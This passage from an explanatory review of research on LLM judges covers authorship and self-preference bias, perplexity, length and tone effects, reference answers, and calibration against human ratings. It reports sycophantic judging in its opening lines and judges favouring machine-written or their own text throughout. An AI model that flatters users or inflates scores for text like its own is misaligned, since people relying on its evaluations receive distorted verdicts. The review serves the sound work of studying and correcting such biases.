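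Agreeing with the user can make a grader too harsh. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), students insisted that their correct engineering solutions were wrong, so a sycophantic model would have marked good work down. Gemini 4 Argon still confirmed 98.5% of the correct solutions, and Claude Fable 5.1 confirmed 92.5%. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with survey statements. The models leaned towards answering "no", even where "no" meant agreement.

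Two studies that compared models before and after later training suggest that this training makes them better judges. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) found that it made models in all six families tested better at telling false political claims from true ones. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) found that versions of Gemma and Llama with this training were better than those without it at predicting which scientific papers reviewers accepted and which public comments received a response. But neither measure would show whether the training also made the judges more generous.

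Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) come closest to the right design in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, where models from two families judged short stories at each stage of their training. Later stages made the judges more sensitive to the length and order of the stories. But the judges only compared stories in pairs, so the study can't show whether training raised their scores.

Training can change how readily a model agrees with people. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that five models became more sycophantic and made more errors after researchers trained them to sound warmer. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that empathy is to blame. Neither study concerns grading.

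Instructions to be generous affect some judges' verdicts. *SLMJury* (2026) told judges to give partial credit and not to penalise minor errors. Llama 3.1 8B lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy because it began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. The accuracy of Qwen3 14B, however, varied by less than 0.1 percentage points across six grading personas.

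## Do judges favour a text because a machine wrote it?

Authorship bias is the extra score inflation that a judge gives machine-written text. To measure it, researchers need human-written and machine-written texts for the same task, with scores from both people and the judge.

### Subtracting one gap from the other

Suppose that people and a judge score the same two sets of reports from 1 to 5.

| | Human score | Judge's score | Gap |
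|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written reports | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Human-written reports | 3.8 | 4.1 | 0.3 |

The judge is too generous to both sets. The gap of 0.3 on the human-written reports is ordinary inflation, and subtracting it from the gap on the machine-written ones leaves an authorship bias of 0.9. If *J* and *H* are the average scores from the judge and from people, then:

authorship bias = (*J* − *H* for machine text) − (*J* − *H* for human text)

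Measuring the judge's bias requires human scores as well as the judge's. The judge put the machine-written reports 0.3 points ahead, but people put them 0.6 points behind, so the bias was 0.9 points. If people had also put them 0.3 points ahead, the bias would have been zero.

The calculation is less reliable when people rate the two sets differently. A judge that gave every report a 4 would have gaps of 0.8 and 0.2, and so an apparent bias of 0.6, without favouring either set. Up to 0.6 of the 0.9 in the example could therefore come from score compression. Comparing texts that people rated equally avoids this problem. The calculation can also understate bias, because a judge that already gives machine-written text a 5, the top of the scale, can't score it any higher.

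### The first signs, in news summaries

The G-Eval experiment mentioned earlier used news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5, which annotators had compared in pairs. Liu and colleagues grouped the pairs by whether annotators preferred the human summary, preferred GPT-3.5's, or found them equally good. Their GPT-4 judge gave GPT-3.5's summaries the higher average score in all three groups. The differences were small, with every average between 3.75 and 4. Quality also had some effect on the scores, as the judge rated the human summaries higher in the group where annotators preferred them than in the group where they didn't.

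Liu and colleagues suggested two explanations. One is that the summaries were hard to tell apart. The annotators' agreement was only 0.07 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so their preferences are a weak standard of quality. The other is that a model may use the same criteria to judge summaries as to write them.

Machine authorship doesn't guarantee a high score from an LLM judge. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?*, ChatGPT rated human-written stories above stories by GPT-2, a much weaker model, and English teachers did the same.

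Researchers then began to study self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from the model it runs on. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) found it in the scoring of summaries. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person and picked the better one. All three preferred their own, most strongly when the alternative was human-written. In a separate task, GPT-4 correctly identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

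Nobody rated these summaries for quality, but the models' judgments of each other's summaries still point to self-preference. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's, at least one of them must be wrong. That argument doesn't work for the human-written summaries, because people weren't among the judges, so the models' summaries may have been better than those.

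### Stories by people and by models

There are better measurements for fiction. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) used 100 short stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each wrote 20 stories from other prompts in the same collection. Volunteers, 115 in all, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, and so did Llama 3.3 70B, which was given one story and one criterion at a time. Neither the volunteers nor the judge was told who had written each story.

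The volunteers found the two sets of stories about equally good, so subtracting one gap from the other is a fairly safe way to measure authorship bias. For novelty, they gave the machine-written stories 3.18 and the human ones 3.03, while the judge gave 4.90 and 4.20. The judge's scores were therefore higher by 1.72 and 1.17, which makes the authorship bias 0.55. For overall creativity, the bias is almost exactly zero, but that figure means little because the judge's scores were too close to the maximum to reveal a preference. It gave every machine-written story a 5 and the human ones an average of 4.90.

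Averaged over all eleven criteria, the judge inflated scores by 1.59 points for machine-written stories and 1.34 for human-written ones. Authorship bias therefore accounted for only about a sixth of the inflation on the machine-written stories. The bias might have been larger on a scale with a higher maximum, but the judge clearly overrated both kinds of story.

Tutone and colleagues call the result self-preference, but the judge, Llama, didn't write any of the stories. If it was biased, it favoured something that text by different models has in common. There were also only about two human ratings per story. Nine in ten volunteers were native Italian speakers, and the stories were available in Italian as well as English. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so some volunteers may have read them in a machine's wording, which could have hidden a real difference.

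The choice of human raters greatly affected the results of an earlier study. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) asked 60 people and 60 models for stories of about five sentences that used three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two psychology graduate students with experience of creative writing served as experts and rated all 431 usable stories. Non-experts rated 273 of them, with five ratings per story, and Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 rated all 431. None of the human raters knew which stories came from machines.

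| Average creativity score | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

Measured against the experts' scores, the judges rated the machine stories 1.93 points too high and the human stories 1.17 points too low. The difference between these errors is an authorship bias of 3.10 points. Because the errors partly cancel, the judges' overall inflation was only about 0.4 points, and an evaluation that reported just the average would have missed most of the problem. Compressing scores into a narrow range can't explain a bias this large, because a judge that gave every story the same score would show an apparent bias of 1.25 points. Measured against the non-experts' scores, however, the authorship bias is only 0.65 points.

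*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) also found that trained and general readers disagree. In the study, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared excerpts by expert writers with excerpts by prompted models. The odds that a trained reader would choose the human excerpt for its quality were about eight to one. General readers favoured the models' excerpts, though they hardly agreed with one another.

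Trained readers may notice faults that other people and LLM judges overlook. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* (2023) said they recognised machine-written stories by metaphors that added nothing, endings that went off in several directions, and characters who appeared and vanished without affecting the plot. They didn't rely on grammar. But experts may also mark a story down because they suspect a machine wrote it. Those in the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues guessed the author correctly 94% of the time, so hiding the source gave little protection against this bias.

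### Nine judges and the overlap with human summaries

If judges like something about machine writing, their preference should weaken as a machine's text becomes more like a person's. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine judges with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers took 562 news and how-to articles with human-written summaries of 95 to 105 words, and asked models to summarize each article in about 100 words. They measured the similarity of two summaries by averaging four BLEU and ROUGE scores. The models' summaries rarely scored above 0.55, so the researchers also had models reword the human summaries while keeping many of the long phrases.

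Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a preference only if it was the same both times. Judges seldom chose the human summary at any level of overlap. They chose the machine's summary most often when it shared few phrases with the human one. As the overlap grew, they increasingly chose whichever summary came first, or whichever came second. Mistral 7B, for example, preferred the machine's summary in both orders in fewer than a quarter of cases once the overlap passed 0.5. Only the smallest judge didn't follow this pattern. The preference extended to summaries by a model with only 1 billion parameters, so the judges weren't just favouring more capable models.

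Part of this pattern would appear in any comparison, because nobody can strongly prefer one of two nearly identical texts. But the judges rarely preferred the human summary when the two were very different, which is more telling. Without human ratings, this result still doesn't establish a bias, because the machine's summaries may have been better.

The control for length may also have been weak. Fang and colleagues selected human summaries of the right length but relied on asking the models for 100 words, and models often miss such targets. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that between 7% and 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, came within 10% of the requested length.

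### Does the judge recognise its own writing?

Self-recognition is the most direct explanation for self-preference. If it is correct, a model that gets better at identifying its own text should also favour that text more. Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on examples from 500 articles until they could pick out their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The models' preference for their own summaries increased as their recognition improved. The relation between recognition and preference stayed the same when the researchers also trained the models on unrelated properties, such as length and the number of vowels.

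Another test changes only the name attached to a text. Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on two sets of summaries. On one set, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as their own. They didn't clearly do so on the other set, and Llama 2 didn't clearly do so on either. Labels can also lead a model to favour a rival. According to *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude scored one text 0.77 higher when the label named a rival model, while Gemini scored another text 0.28 lower.

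Much of what looks like self-preference may just be poor judging. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at cases where a judge had written the worse of two answers and asked how likely it was to vote for that answer anyway. They then replaced it with an equally bad answer by another model. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts as self-preference:

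self-preference = *P*(vote for own bad answer) − *P*(vote for another model's bad answer)

On a set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5 7B favoured its own inferior answers over other models' by only 4.9 percentage points. It gave its own a 37.6% chance of being the better answer, compared with about 32.7% for those from other models.

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. The preference disappeared when the researchers repeated the summary experiments of Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models'. Some judges still showed a real effect, especially larger Qwen models on multiple-choice questions.

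This result is a strong reason to doubt that judges favour their own text, but it doesn't rule out a bias towards machine-written text in general. A judge that favoured all machine-written text equally would have a self-preference of zero, because swapping one model's answer for another's would leave the bias unchanged. In the story ratings, the judges used by Ismayilzada and colleagues correctly guessed whether a person or a machine had written a story only 71% of the time. They were right less often than either group of human raters, yet they favoured the machines' stories by the widest margin.

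### Or does it prefer what it finds predictable?

A judge might favour machine-written text because the text is familiar. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which describes how well a language model predicts a text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave each token in the text, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. If the probability is 0.1, the perplexity is 10. A model's own text usually has low perplexity under that model, and text by similar models may too, so this explanation could cover both self-preference and a broader preference for machine-written text.

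The volunteers in the study by Tutone and colleagues also gave slightly higher ratings to predictable stories, so low perplexity isn't a fault in itself. The test is whether judges reward predictability more than people do. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4 did so when it rated news summaries that experts had also rated. The summaries it gave a 5 had lower perplexity than those the experts gave a 5, and the summaries it scored low had higher perplexity than those the experts scored low. GPT-4 also gave lower scores to summaries of articles that were hard to predict, but the experts' ratings showed no such relation. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found much the same for chatbot responses, whether or not the judge had written them.

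These are correlations, and familiar text may score well for other reasons. A stricter test compares a judge's own outputs with other models' outputs of similar perplexity. If familiarity were the whole cause, self-preference would disappear in this comparison. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the result as a ratio that is above 1 when judges favour themselves. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for medical questions, so familiarity can't fully explain the preference on the programming tasks. The ratio there was as high as 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own. Those outputs may also be the most typical of the model's style, so recognition itself needn't be the cause.

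### Length, tone and formatting

Models often write more than people do, and judges tend to favour longer text. Zarei and colleagues had four models summarize 200 science articles from *The Guardian* and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although the average difference was only 13 or 14 words. The researchers then had the models rewrite their summaries until each was about a tenth as long as its article, and the longer one won 57%. A few more words can hold another fact, so some of the original advantage may have been deserved. The researchers didn't collect human ratings that could help settle this. One model served as both writer and judge, and it showed no overall self-preference.

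In the five-sentence stories, the number of different words was the best positive predictor of creativity scores from both the LLM judges and the non-experts, but it hardly affected the experts' scores. The experts gave higher scores to stories that differed in meaning from the others written with the same three words, while the LLM judges gave those stories lower scores. The models' stories were longer and more alike (33 included the phrase "in the heart of the"), so either feature could have led the LLM judges to prefer them. But the analysis didn't include authorship as a separate factor, and length and similarity would still have predicted the scores if the judges favoured machine writing for some other reason.

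Length can't be the whole explanation, at least for academic papers. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), LLM reviewers favoured papers written by LLMs even though those papers were shorter than the human ones and had shorter sentences and paragraphs.

Researchers can test the effect of tone by rewriting a text without changing its content. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with answers to 4,500 questions. Among other changes, they added scholarly words, plausible citations, or a statement that an expert had carefully revised the answer. Other versions named GPT-4 or GPT-2 as the author. Seven judges scored the results from 1 to 10. Unfavourable changes lowered scores a lot, while favourable ones had smaller effects. If that holds generally, a confident tone may help machine-written text mainly by avoiding the penalties judges give to hesitant or rough prose.

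Formatting needs a similar test, in which a judge scores human and machine texts with and without their headings, bullet points and bold type. If formatting causes the bias, removing it should shrink the difference between the two gaps.

### Looking inside the judge

Xu and colleagues also examined what these changes do inside three of the judges. They recorded the models' activations as each judge read an answer with and without a misleading cue. Using cases where the cue had clearly moved the score, they worked out a typical direction of change for each kind of cue. They could then add that change to the activations at one layer, or subtract it:

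new activations = old activations + *α* × direction

A positive *α* made the judge score an unaltered answer as though it contained the cue, and a negative *α* moved the score of an answer with the cue back towards the original. Random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. A simple predictor based on these directions could also anticipate which answers would lose points on three benchmarks that the researchers hadn't used to build it. It scored 0.82 on a measure where 0.5 is chance, while a predictor that used only the text scored about 0.63.

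This is good evidence that the directions can control a judge's scores, although the researchers don't claim that the bias normally arises through them alone. It doesn't show that judges have an internal preference for machine writing, because the base answers all came from models and the study varied what an answer claimed about its author or how it presented itself. To test for authorship bias this way, researchers would need human and machine texts that people had rated equally good. If they found a direction that separated the two, they could subtract it and see whether the judge's scores for machine text fell towards its scores for human text.

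### What if the machine's text is better?

A judge that prefers machine-written text may be right, since people often prefer it too. When participants in *LLM or Human?* (2026) chose between three versions of research abstracts, 45% preferred the human abstract that an LLM had edited, while 27% to 28% chose each of the others, one purely human and one fully generated. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also tended to prefer scientific text that an LLM had improved, mainly because they found it clearer and more exciting. They disagreed about which version seemed more trustworthy.

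Self-preference may also reflect real differences in quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were correct. But when strong models were wrong, they favoured their own wrong answers more than weaker models did.

Writing has no answer key, so researchers often use other LLMs to judge which text is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference by subtracting such a "gold" score from the judge's own score. This can show that a judge favours its own text more than other models do, but it can't detect a preference for machine writing that all the models share, because that would raise the gold score too. Detecting a shared preference requires human ratings.

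| Study | What it compares | How it establishes quality |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Human and machine summaries | Annotators' preferences |
| Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2024 | Human and machine stories | Expert and non-expert ratings |
| Tutone and colleagues, 2026 | Human and machine stories | Volunteers' ratings |
| Panickssery and colleagues, 2024 | A judge's summaries with others, including human ones | No human ratings |
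| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | Human and machine summaries | No human ratings |
| Roytburg and colleagues, 2026 | A judge's answers with other models' | Answer keys or other LLMs |

All three studies with human ratings found that judges favoured machine-written text more than people did, so better writing can't explain the whole preference. How much it explains depends on whose ratings are used as the standard. Non-experts who rated the five-sentence stories also preferred the machine-written ones, but less strongly than the judges did, while experts preferred the human-written text.

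In these three studies, the judges evaluated news summaries and short stories without a human reference. The figures can't be applied to a long research report, where a person's original argument or a machine's polished padding could affect the score far more.

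## What makes a good reference, and when does one do harm?

References serve different purposes. An accountant's answer to the lease question described earlier gives the correct figure. A model essay that earned full marks shows what the top of the scale means. A journalist's summary of a news story is only one acceptable summary, because another journalist might have picked other facts. References seem to do most harm when a judge treats one acceptable text as the only right answer.

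### One right answer, or one of many

When a question has a single right answer, LLM judges that can see it come close to human verdicts. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had three models answer 100 questions from each of three collections. Three human graders and three LLM judges then marked the answers true or false with the correct answer in view. The judges' majority never passed more answers than the human majority in any of the nine combinations of model and collection, and the largest gap was seven percentage points.

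*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, which three researchers at the company Hosho published in October 2026, compares this situation with one in which many answers are acceptable. Its main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items that a judge flags and the share of correct items that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. On 500 pairs of true and false answers to factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.645 when given only the question and the answer. It reached 0.852 when also given a passage containing the relevant facts, and 0.919 when given the reference answer instead of the passage.

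Part of that last gain is mechanical, because a correct answer to such a question repeats the reference and the judge can recognise it by matching the words. With the reference, the judge wrongly flagged only 4.4% of correct answers. The share of false answers it caught is a fairer comparison, on which the reference was only slightly better than the passage (88.2% against 85.0%). By these figures, about three-quarters of the reference's lead over the passage came from recognising correct answers, the easier half of the task.

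The researchers ran a similar test on news summaries, using 632 sentences that people had marked as containing an error or not. Each article also had a human-written reference summary. The table shows how well the judge found the errors when given different material alongside the summary it was checking.

| Judge also saw | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
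|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| Reference summary | About 95% | 85% | 0.552 | 0.535 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 | 0.579 |

Giving the judge the article raised its precision, the share of flagged sentences that were faulty, from 0.544 to 0.739. Adding a correct reference summary then lowered precision by 0.160, removing 82% of that gain.

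The researchers think this happens because a summary leaves out most of an article, and two good summaries leave out different things. Suppose an article reports that a storm closed the port and cut power to 3,000 homes. If the reference mentions only the port, a summary that mentions the homes contains a true sentence that the reference doesn't support, and the judge flags it. The judge could have confirmed the sentence in the article, but it seems to have relied mostly on the reference even when it had both. The researchers suspect that comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one for the right passage, though they didn't test this.

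If a judge takes marks off for every error it thinks it has found, a reference like this one will lower its scores, and the average may even be close to the human average. But many of the lost marks would come from true sentences, so a drop in scores after adding a reference isn't enough to show that the judge has improved.

The test covers one collection of summaries and one judge, and it measures error-finding rather than scores. The judge was also harsh without a reference, flagging four out of five correct sentences. Its instructions named the kinds of error to look for, which may have made it stricter than a judge that only gives a mark out of 10.

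### What source material can do that a reference can't

In one example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a user asked a chatbot for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The chatbot replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't include this figure. In three separate runs, a judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

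Using a more expensive judge didn't make up for missing source material. On 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents, three judges had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 when they couldn't see the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 when they could. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

The source has to match the question. When the researchers gave the judge passages that belonged to a different question, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the true source. It also caught more real errors than it did with no source, but apparently only because it flagged more of everything.

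Given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text, the judge found almost as many errors as with the whole source (90.8% against 92.7%) but raised slightly more false alarms. Numbering the sentences of the full source and requiring the judge to cite one for every complaint cut false alarms by about a seventh. This would be easy to try on long research reports, whose sources can run to hundreds of pages, although the researchers tested it only on 166 much shorter answers.

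### When a system acts on the judge's complaints

Developers often feed a judge's comments back to the model so that it can revise its work. The same study tested this with instructions containing constraints that a program could check, such as a required length or keyword. Two small open models wrote 1,080 responses, which met 84% of the constraints. A judge then commented on each response without seeing the instruction, and the models revised their responses accordingly. The revised responses met only 70% of the constraints. The revisions fixed 90 failures but broke 331 constraints that the first drafts had met.

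Telling the models to revise, without any comments, raised the share to 87%. Comments from a judge that could see the instruction raised it to 88%, and an exact list of failures from the checking program raised it to 90%. On a subset of 300 responses, the share fell from 85% to 73%, 71% and then 68% over three rounds of blind feedback.

Few developers would hide the whole instruction from a judge, so the researchers also tested a more realistic case, in which the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints. This happens when the constraints are in a separate system prompt (standing instructions that the developer gives the model). The share of constraints met still fell by 8 percentage points. A reference wouldn't obviously help here, because the judge can't tell from one good response which of its features the instruction required.

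Revision can make answers worse even when no judge is involved. On school arithmetic problems, a bare instruction to revise cut the share of correct solutions from 88% to 69%, a larger drop than the blind judge's comments caused.

The study's measurements held up better than its theory. The researchers started from a 1950s theory of how machines regulate themselves and wrote down 83 testable predictions before running the relevant experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the bar they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions failed. Repeat runs gave nearly the same figures. Both predictions about references on news summaries held, but the test of references on factual questions was exploratory. The researchers kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when the predictions were written.

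### When the judge believes something else

A correct reference helps only if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving thirteen judges wrong references on purpose. For a question whose answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the reference might name another goalkeeper, such as Jens Lehmann, or someone with no connection to football. The judge then graded one answer that matched the wrong reference and one that matched the correct one. Its task was to grade by the reference it had, so it should have accepted the first answer and rejected the second.

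Many judges didn't. The table shows their accuracy on science questions.

| Judge | Original reference | Unrelated wrong reference | Original reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
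| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

The judges' most serious error was rejecting answers that agreed with the reference. Their own beliefs seem to be the cause. When Lee and colleagues used a wrong reference that matched the answer the judge would have given, accuracy barely dropped. Accuracy also dropped less for facts that change quickly, about which a model probably has weaker beliefs.

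When the references for the science questions were unrelated, stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss only from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, but reduced the loss when the wrong reference was plausible.

A judge that disregards a false reference is, in one sense, behaving well. But when the reference is right and the judge is mistaken, the same tendency would leave a wrong answer with a high mark. Judges don't always resist references this way. On the finance questions discussed earlier, GPT-4o followed human references closely even where its own answer had been wrong, perhaps because it was less confident about a lease calculation than about a fact from a science textbook.

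In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, judges had the opposite problem and deferred to false reference solutions. On 1,151 physics questions, the false solutions made the judges' marks less accurate but left the ranking of the answers intact. The judges were newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5 also followed references most closely in the table above. If newer judges do follow references more closely, a correct expert answer will help them more, but an error in the reference will also do more harm.

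A judge may also come up with its own reference. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answers, but 54% when it also saw the questions. The researchers suspect that seeing the question led the judge to think of its own answer and mark down any that disagreed with it. This explanation is tentative because the two prompts also differed in wording.

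### References that go out of date

A reference answer that was correct when an expert wrote it can be wrong a year later. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) checked the time-sensitive questions in several well-known benchmarks and found that between 24% and 64% of the stored answers were out of date by July 2025. Two of the newer models tested lost the most from this because they gave the current answer more often. A judge that follows an outdated reference will therefore score the better-informed model too low.

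For long reports, the more likely problem is that newer systems write better reports than the reference. Meituan, a Chinese technology company, tested its research agent in September 2026 with RACE, which expresses a report's marks as a percentage of the combined marks for that report and a reference report. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), the references were still the ones that Gemini Deep Research had produced in April 2025. Meituan's system scored 55.25, ahead of the current research agents from OpenAI (54.95), Anthropic (53.43) and Google (50.21). A score above 50 means that the judge gave the new reports higher marks than the references, so the references can no longer serve as examples of an excellent report.

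Old references also limit how far scores can rise. The judge can't give a report more than 10, so if it gives the reference *R* points, the highest possible score is:

maximum = 100 × 10 / (10 + *R*)

If the judge gives a reference 8, the maximum score is 55.6. If it marks the old reports highly, the best systems will be close to their limit, and several very good ones will end up with almost the same score.

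One reason to keep old references is that new results could not be compared with earlier ones if the references were replaced. But that comparison is already flawed, because the judge has changed from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5. A benchmark could keep the old references and add newer, stronger ones, ideally written by human experts, to distinguish between the leading systems.

### Good texts that are built differently

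The storm example concerned a single sentence. A long report can also differ from a reference in its order, emphasis and choice of evidence, so a judge has many more chances to mistake a difference for a fault. The strict judge of the Korean fire-safety answers sometimes made this mistake.

*GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) uses references for very long texts. The benchmark has 81 practice cases for the German state examination in public law, each with a reference solution that averages about 7,080 words. Three LLM judges compare a model's essay with the solution section by section and score it. The prompt tells them to credit departures from the solution only if they are legally sound. That rule is sensible, but to apply it a judge must assess arguments that the reference doesn't contain, and the reference gives no help with those.

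Models whose citations overlapped more with the solution's tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.94 across 32 models). This could reflect quality, since good essays on the same case should cite much of the same law, or it could mean that the judges reward resemblance to the solution. No human graded the essays, so nobody can yet say how much each explanation contributes.

The wording of the prompt may reduce the risk. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that earlier prompts, which gave judges a reference but little guidance on using it, brought only modest improvements. It tested two fuller instructions. Under the first, the judge chose whichever of two texts came closer to the reference in quality and content while still doing what the user had asked. Under the second, the judge considered only which text was more similar to the reference in meaning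 and style. For open-ended writing, the first is safer in principle, because an original text can match a reference in quality without resembling it.

A direct test would need two experts to write equally good reports with different structures. The judge would score one report using the other as the reference. If the scored report lost many marks, the judge would be rewarding imitation of the reference.

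### Showing the judge several points on the scale

Even an excellent reference shows only one point on a scale. A judge might learn from it what a 10 looks like, but not how much worse a 6 is. Several texts scored by human graders can show more of the range.

It matters that people score the examples a judge is shown. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a method that shows the judge a good response, a bad one or both from the same category, with scores that the judge model itself produced. This may make its later scores more consistent with one another, but if it gives a 9 to an example that people would give a 6, its later scores will be inflated too.

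Marked examples don't necessarily teach a judge to recognise quality. In the physics study, judges also marked 55 scripts of five short essays each. Without examples, the judges were harsher than the human markers and their marks varied more. Examples with marks brought their average close to the human average, but their marks then varied less than the human ones. Their ranking of the scripts still had almost no relation to the human ranking, so their marks became more like those of judge B in the table near the start. The researchers acknowledge that the human markers may not have agreed well enough among themselves to provide a firm ranking.

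*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with answers to medical questions in three Indian languages. Scores from three open models had about a third of the spread of human scores. Adding examples to the prompt raised this to about 62%, but the correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.12. Most of the extra spread was therefore unrelated to what people thought of the answers.

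A score in the prompt can also bias the judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) added a made-up earlier score, always below the pass mark, to the material about the text under review, and concludes that such scores compromise a judge's independence. Scores should therefore appear only beside the examples, and a judge grading a revised draft shouldn't see the previous draft's score.

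With any prompt, developers can test the ends of the scale using texts whose scores they know in advance. Zubaer and colleagues gave their judges three such controls for every case. The reference solution, submitted as a candidate's answer, scored 100 on all 81 cases. The expert solution to a different case scored 0, as did an answer that only repeated the facts. The solution to a different case is particularly useful for detecting inflation because it is fluent, professional legal writing that answers the wrong question.

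The three controls are easy tests for a judge that has the reference solution, as the researchers point out, and they don't check the middle of the scale. One judge gave essays by Claude Opus 5 an average score of 70, and another gave them 90. Claude Opus 5 also graded 21 essays. It agreed with the panel about the worst ones, but its scores rose by only about 5.6 points for every 10 that the panel's rose, so the gap widened as the essays got better. It seemed to penalise invented legal provisions and reversed conclusions more heavily than the panel did. If its scores were right, the panel inflated the scores of the better essays even though it had a full reference solution and passed all three controls.

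### Choosing what to show the judge

These results suggest a rough procedure for deciding between a reference, source material and a rubric:

1. Decide what would count as a fault, and put the specific requirements in the rubric. If the text had to follow hidden instructions or a policy, show the judge those too.
2. If the text must be faithful to documents, show the judge the relevant passages and ask it to cite one for each complaint. Don't add a single reference text as further evidence of what is true.
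3. If there is one right answer, include it after an expert has checked it. Record the date, and check it again if the facts could have changed.
4. If many different texts could be excellent, use several examples with human marks, preferably with different structures, and tell the judge that they illustrate quality rather than required content.
5. Run the controls from the German law benchmark, and add a good text that differs from the reference. Repeat them when the judge model changes, since *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that upgrading to a newer version of the same model could shift essay scores by up to 13% of the scale.
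6. Have people score a sample of texts, then run the judge on it with and without the reference. Keep the reference if the scores move closer to the human ones and the ranking doesn't get worse.

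## How can a judge's scores be matched to human ratings?

Developers can rewrite a judge's prompt or rubric, or leave the judge unchanged and convert its scores afterwards. Either way, they need human ratings of some of the texts to check whether the new scores are closer to people's than the old ones were.

### Telling the judge to be strict

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge how to distribute its scores. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 900 research reports without a reference, 100 from each of nine systems. For each task, the judge wrote its own criteria and weights, then scored the report from 0 to 10 on each criterion. In the prompt, the researchers told it that most reports should fall between 4 and 8 and that "scores above 9 should be rare".

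High scores weren't rare for instruction-following, on which six of the nine systems averaged 9.0 or more. Averages for task-specific criteria were lower, from 4.3 to 8.0. The instruction to the judge may have lowered those averages, but Wang and colleagues didn't run the judge without it, so its effect is unknown.

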